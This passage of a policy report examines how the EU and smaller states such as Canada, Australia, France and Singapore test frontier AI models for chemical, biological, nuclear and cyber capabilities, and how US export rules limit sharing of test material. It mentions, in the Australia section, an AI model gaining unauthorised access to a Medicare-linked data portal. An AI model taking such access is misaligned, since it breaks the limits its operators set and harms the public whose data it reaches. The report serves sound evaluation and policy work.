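This wouldn't work if the testers had left out the method that mattered, or if checking an answer required secret knowledge. Both problems are more likely in chemistry than in biology, and the second is worst for nuclear weapons. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances combine governments' intelligence with companies' records of suspicious users and knowledge of their own models. Neither governments nor companies can supply both, and a smaller state without a large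 AI company or intelligence service would have little of either.

Another criticism concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Many assessments assume that novices lack it and can't get it from a chatbot. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this assumption creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In their view, a model can put into words much of what a determined person needs to succeed.

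One Norwegian's success doesn't show how often such people succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. The conversations show that experts recognised the models' advice as accurate, but not that a novice could ask the right questions and then carry out the work.

The best evidence against Brent and McKelvey's view comes from the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI models did not help novices finish the core tasks. Models that could replace practical experience should have helped. But much of the failure came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. The trial is therefore good evidence that Brent and McKelvey overestimated the models of the time, but it gives little reason to think that a lack of tacit knowledge will keep stopping novices.

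Brent and McKelvey want tests that break a project into the elements that decide whether it succeeds and check whether a model can guide someone through each one. The Commission could order such a test under its current contracts. The test would need biologists who have trained beginners, but they would not need access to secret files.

### A small market

Few organisations can do this work, and the same ones are hired repeatedly. SecureBio calls the EU contract its second major government award for biological tests, after one from the American testing centre. It also tests models for OpenAI, whose products the AI Office has to supervise. OpenAI has also used FAR.AI to look for weaknesses in its safeguards.

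Britain has bought from the same market, hiring Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, to provide cyber evaluation and advice for the British institute. In a notice on Find a Tender, its procurement website, the government said it awarded the contract without competition because only Pattern Labs could supply the services. It listed the United States as the place of work. The company's chief executive has advised the AI Office on how to assess models' cyber abilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used its tests.

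This overlap has advantages. A firm that tests unreleased models for their developers learns how to get the best performance from them, and a government that hires it benefits from that experience. Reusing an existing test is also much cheaper than writing one. But if the Virology Capabilities Test has a flaw, every government and company that relies on it will make the same mistake.

Hiring outside specialists also creates two conflicts of interest. A firm that writes private questions for the Commission may use similar ones when it tests a developer's model, which would give that developer an unfair advantage. The Commission can reduce this risk by requiring separate teams for the two jobs. A firm that hopes for more work from OpenAI may also hesitate to tell the Commission that OpenAI's model is dangerous. This conflict is harder to remove, because developers have far more money to spend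 on testing than the AI Office does.

Hiring European firms doesn't rule out conflicts of interest. Capgemini has a partnership with Mistral to sell AI systems to businesses, and Mistral makes general-purpose models that fall under the Act. Technopolis Group, which won the work on risks to society, previously helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Scale, which makes DualChem, has even closer ties to a developer because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025.

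The European Commission is working on rules for the evaluators that companies hire. At a workshop with 19 organisations in July 2026, its AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that an evaluator should be free of managerial, financial and operational influence from the developer. The office still regards these views as provisional. If it strictly required financial independence, it might disqualify many of the most experienced firms.

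The European Commission stated in its invitation that the workshop did not cover experts the Commission itself appoints. The Act separately requires anyone who carries out an official evaluation for the Commission under Article 92 to be independent of AI providers. On a strict reading, a firm that takes money from OpenAI could write the Commission's tests but could not run them on a model in a formal investigation. The AI Office would then need its own staff or members of the scientific panel to run the tests, and would have to train them on the tools before a case arose.

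Relying on American contractors also carries a political risk. In June, for example, a US export order cut off foreign access to Mythos. US rules may also limit what an American firm can share with its foreign staff and clients. In its July action plan, the Commission acknowledged that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and said the EU urgently needs some of this expertise within its borders. The evaluation capacity it plans for 2027 is meant to give developers and the AI Office a European alternative.

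Canada, South Korea or Switzerland could buy a similar service. At the EU's average price, a three-year contract for CBRN tests would cost about €1.5 million, and possibly less if the contractor reused work done for the EU. The buyer should insist on owning any new questions and marking guidance, and on placing a few of its own scientists with the contractor. Otherwise, when the contract ends, it will have ageing tests and no staff who know how to replace them.

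## Canada, Australia, France and Singapore: expertise already held at home

A government that buys tests of AI models' weapons and cyber capabilities from contractors may already employ people who could have written them. Canada, Australia, France and Singapore all have defence laboratories that study chemical agents, as well as government agencies that know how attackers break into networks. Each country also has an AI institute, which usually belongs to a different ministry.

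| | Who has the weapons and cyber expertise | Who runs the AI institute | Public link between them | Relevant tests described in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Suffield Research Centre (chemical and biological defence); Communications Security Establishment (cyber) | The industry ministry | None in the ministry's briefing note on the institute | Model evaluations, with no weapons or hacking tests among the examples given |
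| Australia | Defence Science and Technology Group (CBRN and cyber); Australian Signals Directorate (cyber) | The industry department | The Signals Directorate is a named partner; the defence scientists are not | Joint tests of AI agents that covered cyber threats |
| France | Atomic Energy Commission (nuclear); defence procurement agency (chemical and biological); several cyber agencies | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | The secretariat helps steer the institute, and the national cyber defence agency is a member | Reviews of AI cyber threats, which are not tests of models |
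| Singapore | DSO National Laboratories (chemical and biological defence); the armed forces' digital service (cyber) | A university centre, with the government's media and technology regulator | None among the institute's named backers | Joint tests in several languages, led with Britain |

Two bodies may work together even when there is no public record of it. Defence laboratories rarely say publicly whom they help, and even UK AISI publishes little about its work with Dstl.

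### Canada

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years, or C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of what UK AISI has. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry, describes how it spends the money in its *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the AI minister. CIFAR, a research organisation, funds academics to study questions they choose, while the National Research Council, the government's civilian science agency, works on projects the government chooses. The institute also has an agreement with the developer Cohere to collaborate on safety research and testing.

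The government had started 13 projects of its own when officials wrote the note. Their subjects include deepfakes, safe robots, autonomous AI agents and ways to evaluate models. The subjects of CIFAR's grants include misinformation, fake evidence in the courts and models' bias against some dialects. None of these examples requires a weapons specialist, and the note doesn't mention Canada's chemical defence laboratory or its signals agency.

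The laboratory is the Suffield Research Centre in Alberta, which belongs to the defence ministry. Three university professors inspect it every year to confirm that its work is purely defensive. The Biological and Chemical Defence Review Committee's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes the centre in unusual detail. Suffield has separate sections for biological threats, chemical threats and the treatment of casualties, and it keeps stocks of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents. Canada's police-led response team trains there with live agents, and soldiers from NATO countries normally do so every year.

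These people have handled nerve agents, and specialists with that experience are the hardest to find for a chemical assessment. Suffield suspended or restricted some of its chemical work in 2023, but a chemist can judge whether a model's answer is right without doing laboratory work. The centre also awards research contracts to outside organisations, so it already has procedures for working with people who are not defence staff.

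Canada's cyber expertise is at the Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE), its signals intelligence agency. CSE defends government networks and may also attack foreign ones, which the law calls "active cyber operations". Another part of its mandate allows it to give technical help, but only to federal police and security agencies, the armed forces and the defence ministry. So the AI institute would probably have to ask for advice under CSE's cyber security mandate instead.

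CSE needs the institute's knowledge too. CSE's AI strategy describes large language models as not designed to reason and having "no concept of numeracy". OpenAI's models have since solved UK AISI's Zero Energy range. A hacker who believed that description would write tests that were much too easy.

In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) adds that they will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate. Those channels connect intelligence agencies, so a secret British finding about a model could stop at CSE unless CSE has someone at the institute with the clearance to receive it.

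Canada could run a chemical assessment of a Cohere model without foreign help. It has the model, the chemists and the engineers, and Cohere already has an agreement with the institute. The assessment would also need an arrangement between the industry and defence ministries, and none has been made public.

### Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute is also part of an industry department, but it names the Australian Signals Directorate and the national science agency, CSIRO, as technical partners. It says it also works with the National Intelligence Community, the group of agencies that includes the Directorate. The Directorate defends networks and carries out offensive cyber operations, so the institute can in principle consult people who do both.

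The partnership may already have produced results. In *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech, assistant minister Charlton said that the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operation. Charlton did not name the partners or say what they tested. The two projects that the speech describes in detail concern groups of interacting AI agents and ways to make models do what people intend, and neither requires weapons expertise.

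The Defence Department's Defence Science and Technology Group lists CBRN and cyber among its fields, but the AI institute does not name it as a partner. Australia has therefore announced a link for cyber tests but not for chemical or biological ones.

An incident in June 2026 shows that a formal link may not be enough. An OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal connected to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that officials were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so the government was slow to consider what it meant beyond the immediate breach. The review calls for the technical agencies to share information more readily with the rest of government. It dealt with a breach, not model testing, but if an institute learns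 late what the Signals Directorate knows, its threat models will be delayed too.

The review recommends exploring secondments and technical placements with AI companies, which would teach officials how models work and what developers already know about them. The institute would still need to borrow a nerve-agent chemist separately from the defence scientists.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), it also plans a law, enforced by a regulator, that would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. Someone will have to judge whether an evaluator's chemical tests are sound, and if the regulator has no chemists of its own, the defence scientists are the obvious people to ask.

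Until then, Australia depends on agreements. Digital Watch's *Australia and Anthropic deepen AI safety cooperation* reports that Anthropic has promised to share information about its models' abilities and take part in joint safety evaluations. The institute also has an agreement with UK AISI, and the Signals Directorate has already based public advice on Britain's tests of Mythos.

### What ASPI proposed

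The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published the case for a domestic testing capability before Australia had an AI safety institute. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, argued that other governments could use Australia's dependence on them as a bargaining chip. The EU's five-month wait for Mythos has since made that worry look reasonable, although the EU was waiting mainly for a company rather than a government.

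In September 2025, The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reported a survey of 64 experts in AI and governance. The experts ranked access to dangerous capabilities, such as cyber attacks and CBRN weapons, as the most urgent of five threats, and gave it a 40–50% chance of causing at least moderate harm within five years. For each of the five threats, between 78% and 93% thought the government's measures were inadequate. The article called for an Australian institute that could evaluate these risks itself.

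The survey supports weapons testing less strongly than it appears to. Its question combined hacking with CBRN weapons, and "moderate" harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. One bad cyber attack on a large company can cost more than that, so an expert who thought AI-assisted bioterrorism very unlikely could still have answered 50%. Combining the threats also means the answers don't show which specialists Australia needs most.

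The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) deals with CBRN weapons specifically. It recommends binding rules for developers, a system for reporting incidents and possible new controls on made-to-order DNA. It also proposes that Australia raise AI in the Australia Group, which coordinates its members' export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Australia brought the group together in the 1980s, after Iraq used chemical weapons.

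The government has since taken up much of what ASPI wanted by creating an institute and promising a regulator. But none of the three articles suggests bringing in the Defence Science and Technology Group. The officials who draw up the Australia Group's lists know which chemicals and equipment a weapon-maker would struggle to buy, so they could also help an AI institute choose which steps to test without telling it anything secret.

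### France

France has the widest range of expertise of the four. The military applications division of its Atomic Energy Commission designs the country's nuclear warheads. The defence procurement agency, the DGA, has a chemical and biological laboratory at Vert-le-Petit, south of Paris. France also has an AI developer, Mistral. It is therefore the only one of the four whose warhead designers could test a domestic company's model, as the NNSA did for Anthropic, without secrets leaving the country.

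Its AI institute, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025) names four members:

- ANSSI, the national cyber security agency
- Inria, the national computer science institute
- PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms
- LNE itself, the measurement laboratory in the EU's cyber consortium.

None of them is a weapons laboratory. But the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with a directorate of the economy ministry. The SGDSN coordinates defence and security policy across government, so if INESIA needed help from the DGA or the warhead designers, the request could come from a body they already deal with.

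ANSSI, INESIA's cyber member, has been under the SGDSN since its creation in 2009. It defends networks and does not attack them. France gives offensive work to its foreign intelligence service and the military cyber command. ANSSI can therefore describe how real intruders behave and how well French networks are protected, but it would have to go to those other bodies for experience of attacking a defended target.

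ANSSI already works with defence bodies. It led an analysis of the risks to AI systems with other French organisations, including Inria, LNE, PEReN and AMIAD, the armed forces ministry's AI agency (ANSSI, 2025). Nineteen countries signed the analysis. ANSSI also includes the DGA on a map of the bodies it deals with (ANSSI, 2026).

That analysis covers how an attacker could harm an AI system. Dangerous-capability assessments need different tests because they measure how an AI system could help an attacker. ANSSI has also reviewed threats from and to generative AI, including what is known about attackers' use of these tools (CERT-FR, 2026). The review could be the first draft of a threat model, but someone would then have to run a French model through a cyber range to find out what it adds to an attacker's abilities.

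### Singapore

Singapore's government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The centre partners with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator. IMDA (2026) says that it funds the centre together with the National Research Foundation, and that the digital ministry is also involved in the country's AI safety work. The centre's initial interests were testing and evaluation, safe model design, checks on AI-made content, and governance.

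Singapore's chemical weapons expertise is at DSO National Laboratories, the country's main defence research organisation, which IMDA does not name as a backer. The armed forces also have a Digital and Intelligence Service, which defends military networks and gathers intelligence.

A university institute can publish freely and hire from abroad, but it is poorly suited to secret work because many of its researchers may be foreign citizens and its offices are on an open campus. A Singaporean chemist from DSO could still visit to mark answers based on published science.

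The university hosts Temasek Laboratories, a research centre that does defence work with the defence ministry's support. Staff from another of the university's schools, the armed forces' digital service and the private security company Ensign InfoSecurity contributed to the Cyber Security Agency's *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023*. The report covered cyber threats rather than model testing, but it shows that these people can work on a public document together. They probably know one another already, since Singapore has only about six million people.

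### Chemists whose skill is already tested

Outsiders can rarely check how good a country's defence scientists are. Chemistry is an exception because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on these weapons, designates laboratories to analyse samples for its inspectors. A laboratory must pass a series of demanding proficiency tests to be designated, and at least two designated laboratories analyse each sample.

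The OPCW normally holds these tests twice a year, and they work like this:

1. One experienced laboratory prepares samples of material such as soil, water or solvent. It adds small amounts of chemicals connected with weapons to some of them and leaves others clean.
2. The participants receive the samples without knowing what is in them. They have 15 days to report what they find, and they must support each identification with more than one analytical technique.
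3. Another experienced laboratory evaluates the reports.
4. A participant gets an A for finding all the added chemicals and a B for missing one. Reporting a chemical that isn't there means failing the test.

A designated laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. A laboratory with a 70% chance of an A and a 20% chance of a B on each test would meet this standard only about 64% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.2).

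Laboratories in several small and medium-sized countries have held the designation, including Singapore's DSO, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, the Dutch research organisation TNO, South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, and the Australian and French defence laboratories. Finland's designated laboratory, VERIFIN, belongs to the University of Helsinki, so this expertise doesn't have to be in a defence ministry. Switzerland and South Korea also build AI models.

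The tests measure whether chemists can identify a substance, whereas assessing an AI model requires judging whether a person could make it by following the model's advice. The skills overlap, because chemists at these laboratories often have to make small reference samples, and they study the impurities that different production methods leave behind. Someone who can tell from a trace of impurity how a substance was made can probably tell whether a model's method would work. The tests are much weaker evidence of whether the same person could judge a plan for producing the substance in quantity or spreading it.

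The laboratories that prepare and evaluate these tests also know how to write a problem with a definite answer, keep that answer from the participants and mark reports from strangers consistently. An AI institute has to do all three, and several of those discussed so far had to learn them by trial and error.

The OPCW also checks laboratories during real investigations. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, it sent the laboratories a control sample containing a known chemical alongside the real ones. An AI institute could likewise add a few answers with known faults to the batch it gives its expert markers. If a marker passed a recipe that the laboratory knew would fail, the institute would know not to rely on that marker's other marks.

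### Too few experts, or experts out of reach

A country that publishes no CBRN tests of AI models may lack people who can write them, or its AI institute may be unable to get access to those people.

Canada, Australia and Singapore have no nuclear warhead designers, so the first explanation is clearly right for them where nuclear weapons are concerned. France has designers, so its difficulty would be getting access to them.

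All four governments employ chemists who could mark a model's answers. Canada trains people with live chemical agents at Suffield, and the OPCW has confirmed the skill of the laboratories in Australia, France and Singapore. In cyber, all four have people who defend networks against serious attackers, and Australia and France have publicly linked some of them to their AI institutes. For biology, an institute can hire people from universities and hospitals.

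A laboratory may have the right specialists but none to spare. Suffield's few chemists also have to train soldiers and advise the police, and the committee that inspects the laboratory reports increasing threats from states and other groups. Such a laboratory might reasonably refuse a request to lend a specialist for a year.

But a first set of tests takes less than a year of a chemist's time. If writing and revising each of 40 questions takes three hours, marking each of 50 answers takes half an hour, and the threat model takes 15 hours, the total is 160 hours, or four working weeks. These figures are invented, but they are not small. Testing the next model with the same questions would take only the 25 hours of marking. A shortage of staff would be a convincing explanation only if an institute had asked a defence ministry for those four weeks and the ministry could not find them within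 a year.

A simpler possibility is that the institute hasn't asked Suffield for help because it has other priorities. Canada's institute gives deepfakes and dialect bias as examples of its work, which are sensible subjects for a small budget. A government that wants models tested for weapons capabilities has to tell its institute so, because an institute that studies deepfakes has no reason to contact Suffield.

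Agencies with weapons and cyber expertise can lack AI expertise. CSE expects to have trouble hiring and keeping data scientists, and its outdated account of language models suggests why it needs them. A chemical defence laboratory may have nobody who knows how to get the best performance out of a model, so lending it an AI engineer for a month could be as useful as borrowing one of its chemists.

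For these four countries, poor access explains the gap in chemistry and much of the gap in cyber better than a lack of experts does. Poor access can also be quicker to fix, because an agreement between two ministries can take a few months, while training a nerve-agent chemist takes many years.

### Lending a specialist to the institute

A secondment is the easiest arrangement to start. The seconded chemist works at the institute in the same room as the engineers, writing threat models and questions and marking answers. When a model gives an odd answer, the engineers can ask the chemist about it at once. They can also see which parts of the marking guidance the chemist relies on and which a machine could apply.

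The chemist doesn't have to be full-time. Coming one day a week for 45 weeks would provide 45 days and take a fifth of the chemist's working time from the laboratory. On the figures above, the first set of tests would take about 20 of those days, and the rest would be enough to mark eight more models.

The weakness is that the chemists know secret information but can't use it openly. In an ordinary office, they can't explain that a question matters because of an intelligence report. They may also reveal something by accident, for example by writing ten questions about a step that the open literature treats as unimportant. The laboratory should therefore read the questions before the institute uses them.

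Secondments also end, and if the chemist worked alone, nobody will be left to write harder questions for the next model. Seconding two people with overlapping terms would avoid this, as would an agreement that the chemist can return for a few days whenever a new model comes out.

### Giving a joint team security clearances

In a joint team, a few of the institute's engineers get security clearances and work with the specialists in a secure room. Together they can discuss secret reports about what specific groups are attempting and choose tests to match. This arrangement suits cyber work particularly well, because people who know how a hostile group operates can watch the model on the range and say whether it behaves like that group.

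Vetting makes the arrangement slow to set up and excludes many of the engineers an institute would most like to have. Australia's institute has recruited people who worked at UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and Singapore's is part of an international university. But not everyone needs a clearance. Two vetted engineers could take the test software into the secure room and bring back a finding that the rest of the institute is allowed to read.

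The team's mistakes could stay hidden from outsiders, as may have happened in the NNSA's tests of Claude. Canada already has a partial remedy in the professors who inspect Suffield. They come from ordinary universities, yet they take part in a classified discussion of current threats, examine the laboratories and question the staff in private. They then publish a report with criticisms and recommendations. In 2025 they made two new recommendations and were still pursuing nine from earlier years.

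A similar panel could inspect secret AI tests. Without publishing the questions, it could report whether the testers had chosen a sensible comparison group, whether two experts marking the same answer agreed, and whether the finding followed from the marks. A foreign government would find that more persuasive than the laboratory's word alone. Canada could even ask the existing committee to do this, although it would need to add a member who understands language models.

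### Taking the model to the laboratory

The third arrangement is to bring the model to the specialists, as Anthropic did with Claude and the NNSA. This is the only safe choice when the marking guidance is secret.

This would be easier for Cohere and Mistral than it was for Anthropic, because they sell models that customers can run on their own machines. A defence laboratory could install one much as a bank does. Models that anyone can download are easier still. The laboratory would need suitable computers and an engineer who can run the model well. A chemist working alone might get poor answers and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

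A laboratory could also check some of the model's advice by experiment, which a secondee in an office or a team in a meeting room cannot do. The chemical weapons treaty allows members to make small amounts of banned agents for protective purposes. But a defence laboratory that followed an AI's instructions for making one could alarm neighbouring countries, even if its purpose was innocent. The laboratory would be wiser to use a harmless chemical that requires similar techniques, and to let outside inspectors see the records.

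As with Claude, the developer would learn little. If the laboratory reported only that the model gave worrying help with production, the developer might add a broad filter that also blocked honest chemists. The laboratory can reduce this risk by writing a second, harmless set of questions that tests the same skills, which the developer can use to check whether its changes work.

A government can combine these arrangements. For chemistry, it could start with a one-day-a-week secondment and send the model to the laboratory only if its score on the open questions is worrying. For cyber, Australia could turn its existing partnership with the Signals Directorate into a joint team. France could take a Mistral model to its warhead designers at the SGDSN's request.

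The main obstacle may be that a defence laboratory has little to gain. It gives up its chemists' time, takes on the risk of a leak and gets no credit if the AI institute publishes the results. In return, the institute could pay for the chemists' hours and lend an engineer to help the laboratory learn to use AI in its own research. If that isn't enough, someone senior to both ministries has to settle the matter. France gave that job to the SGDSN from the start, while Canada and Australia would have to take it to the officials who serve their prime ministers.

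## US rules on sharing test material and models with foreigners

US export rules may apply when an American company writes the test questions, marks the answers or supplies the model, even to a conversation with a foreigner inside the United States. The rules therefore matter to the EU, which hired FAR.AI and SecureBio, and to every government that wants to test American models or learn from American tests. A Swiss chemist needs no US permission to write questions for a Swiss model and mark its answers.

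During 2026, US officials also restricted foreign access to models in ways the published rules gave little reason to expect. A smaller state can sometimes negotiate access despite a written rule, but it has less to negotiate about when the barrier is an official's request that may lapse within weeks.

### Two sets of export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items.

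*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR and the ITAR both apply to information as well as goods. The EAR control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company's unpublished method for producing Nipah virus would count. The ITAR control "technical data", roughly the equivalent for military items, including biological agents adapted for war. Southern Illinois University's *United States Munitions List (USML) Category XIV Chemicals and Biologicals Listing* includes agents with artificial genetic changes expected to make them last longer in the field. A tester who asks a model first about producing a pathogen and then about making it hardier may therefore move from the Commerce Department's EAR to the State Department's ITAR within one conversation.

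The ITAR apply to information whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, an American legal research group, on models from four US developers. The institute and an ITAR expert asked only straightforward questions, and every model produced information that the ITAR probably control. Nobody built anything to check whether the information was correct.

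The article argues that the company that runs the model is the exporter in such a case and could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering. The developer of an American model may therefore be exporting the answers when a foreign institute questions the model with the safeguards off.

Nuclear material mostly falls under other laws. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Energy Department controls technology for producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and weapon designs are Restricted Data.

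### Deemed exports

Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, an American who shows a controlled prompt to a Canadian colleague in the United States is treated as having exported it to Canada. US permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose.

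The EAR and ITAR treat people with more than one nationality differently. Under the EAR, BIS considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for researchers, says that the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residency. A virologist who was a Lebanese citizen before becoming Canadian would therefore count as only Canadian at the Commerce Department, but as both Canadian and Lebanese at the State Department. An institute that recruits internationally, as UK AISI does, can't assume that two colleagues with the same passport are both allowed to read the same file.

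### Published information and private tests

Both sets of rules have an exclusion for public information. The EAR exclude fundamental research and anything published without restrictions on passing it on, including on an open website. The ITAR exclusion is narrower and covers only information made public in certain ways, such as through bookshops, public libraries or university research that is ordinarily published.

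Test material often falls outside both exclusions because testers keep it private. The European Commission prefers private tests, so its American contractors are more likely to need permission to send them.

A model's answer isn't automatically public, even if the model was trained only on public sources, because the answer may combine them in a new way and only one user sees it.

A test's overall results are much easier to share. BIS says that information outside its definition of technology isn't subject to the EAR. A statement that a model scored 52% and beat the experts doesn't help anyone produce a virus, so it should be free to share abroad. The rules mainly affect the questions, marking guidance and transcripts, which another government would need to check the score or run the test itself.

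### Sending results to a Canadian and an Emirati

Suppose an American evaluator has tested a model on biology and wants two foreign specialists to check her grading: a Canadian at Canada's AI institute and an Emirati who works on the Falcon models in Abu Dhabi. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, but the United Arab Emirates does not.

Her report has four pages, and the table shows what she needs before sending each one.

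| What the page contains | To the Canadian | To the Emirati |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores and answers taken from published papers | Nothing | Nothing |
| An unpublished method for producing Nipah virus | Nothing | A Commerce licence, unless an exception applies |
| An unpublished method for producing ricin, a toxin | A Commerce licence | A Commerce licence |
| Advice on adapting an agent for military use | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |

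Until December 2023, the second page would have needed a licence even for Canada. BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed the requirement for exports of most controlled pathogens and toxins, and the related technology, to Australia Group members. BIS reasoned that all 43 members had effective export controls of their own. In 2021 it had approved about 1,000 applications for such exports to members and denied none, so the requirement had only delayed those exports.

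According to *Proliferation of chemical and biological weapons*, BIS still requires a licence to export technology for producing ricin or saxitoxin to any country, including Australia, Britain and Canada. These are the two toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly.

For the Emirati, BIS would decide case by case whether the information could make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. It considers the country's record on proliferation, its export controls and whether the recipient can store the material securely. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a first licence can take a month or more. SecureBio had less than three weeks to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so an evaluator who applied on the day a model arrived would probably get the licence too late.

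Under an exception for cooperating governments, an evaluator can send controlled technology without a licence to a foreign ministry or agency that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The recipient must use it for official, non-commercial purposes. A health ministry might qualify, but a developer building models for release would find it harder. Singapore, another country outside the Australia Group, has placed its AI institute in a university, so the institute might have to ask a ministry to receive the results.

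The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents. This information is therefore as hard to send to Canada as to the United Arab Emirates. The State Department lists such exclusions in a chart. In the 2014 version on the US government site GovInfo, an item excluded by one row stays excluded even if another row would allow it.

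The evaluator's best course is to send the first two pages to the Canadian at once and have American specialists check the others. This works only if she planned the report to be split this way, because one paragraph about military use could delay a whole transcript.

She also has to consider what she knows about the recipient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EAR have for more than 30 years prohibited people from exporting anything they know would help a weapons programme. The prohibition applies even to exports that are exempt from licensing.

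The Canadian would need the same licence as the evaluator to forward the second page to Abu Dhabi, because the EAR still apply to American information after it leaves the US. If the Canadian institute worked the American material into a larger document of its own, that document could fall outside the EAR for most destinations, provided the controlled American part made up no more than 25% of its value. The institute would first have to file a one-time report with BIS. It would also have to put a price on a page of test answers, which is harder than pricing a licence for an industrial process.

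The EAR forbids Americans, even those working abroad, to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith safety test doesn't break this rule, but they want BIS to confirm it. Confirmation might also be useful to the American who leads UK AISI's red team.

### Proposals to exempt safety tests

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that both agencies publish guidance on how the rules apply to biological tests and promise to answer licence requests within a set time. They also propose that each agency create a safe harbour, a standing exception that lets approved organisations share test material with foreign specialists without asking each time. The organisations might have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits, and the exception might cover only people from low-risk countries.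 Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the agencies to deal with chemical, radiological and nuclear tests at the same time.

OpenAI asked for a looser arrangement in an October 2025 letter to the White House that was mainly about electricity supply. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asks for the Commerce and State Departments to issue a general authorisation for exports and deemed exports connected with CBRN safety work, or to confirm that companies don't need one. He says companies would use "vetted personnel" but proposes no audits and no limit by country.

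In the example, the safe harbour would help the Canadian mainly with the third and fourth pages, since the second is already free to share. The Emirati might not benefit if the United States did not count the UAE as low-risk. OpenAI's version could help both specialists, but it would also make companies more responsible for deciding whom to trust with their models' most dangerous answers. A foreign intelligence service would obviously want to get someone onto such a team. The safe harbour's audits and record-keeping seem reasonable conditions for avoiding the licence.

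Keeping some legal pressure on developers may also be useful. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a company that may be liable for exporting its model's answers has a reason to find out what those answers are. An exemption for tests would keep that incentive if the company could still be liable for the same answers after release.

When Just Security published its article, neither agency had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. On 17 August 2026, BIS's list of what falls outside the EAR still had no entry for AI safety tests. BIS may have eased sharing in less visible ways, since it can also create exceptions elsewhere in its rules or give a company a multi-year licence. Commerce's most prominent action on AI models in 2026 made sharing harder.

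### Executive Order 14409 and the secret benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day vetting programme. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* how the government chooses the models. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". After the vetting, the developer releases the model to "trusted partners" that it has chosen with the government.

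The order gave agencies until 1 August to build the benchmark and the programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered model, and that the programme could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or 30 days proved too short. The final process applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Closed models are those whose developers don't let others download the weights.

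A classified benchmark keeps attackers from learning which abilities worry the NSA, but it also keeps foreign developers such as Mistral and Cohere from learning how close their models come to the American threshold. A foreign institute that tests models on its own cyber range can't tell whether the NSA would have reached the same conclusion. The United States could share this information with Canada or Britain through Five Eyes channels, but France, Japan and South Korea would need another arrangement.

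The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the organisations on their lists of early users. The article relies on two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, and the White House calls participation voluntary. If the sources are right, a foreign institute that wants early access to a model needs the US government's approval as well as the developer's.

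### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The executive order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other legal powers to impose a licence requirement on one company.

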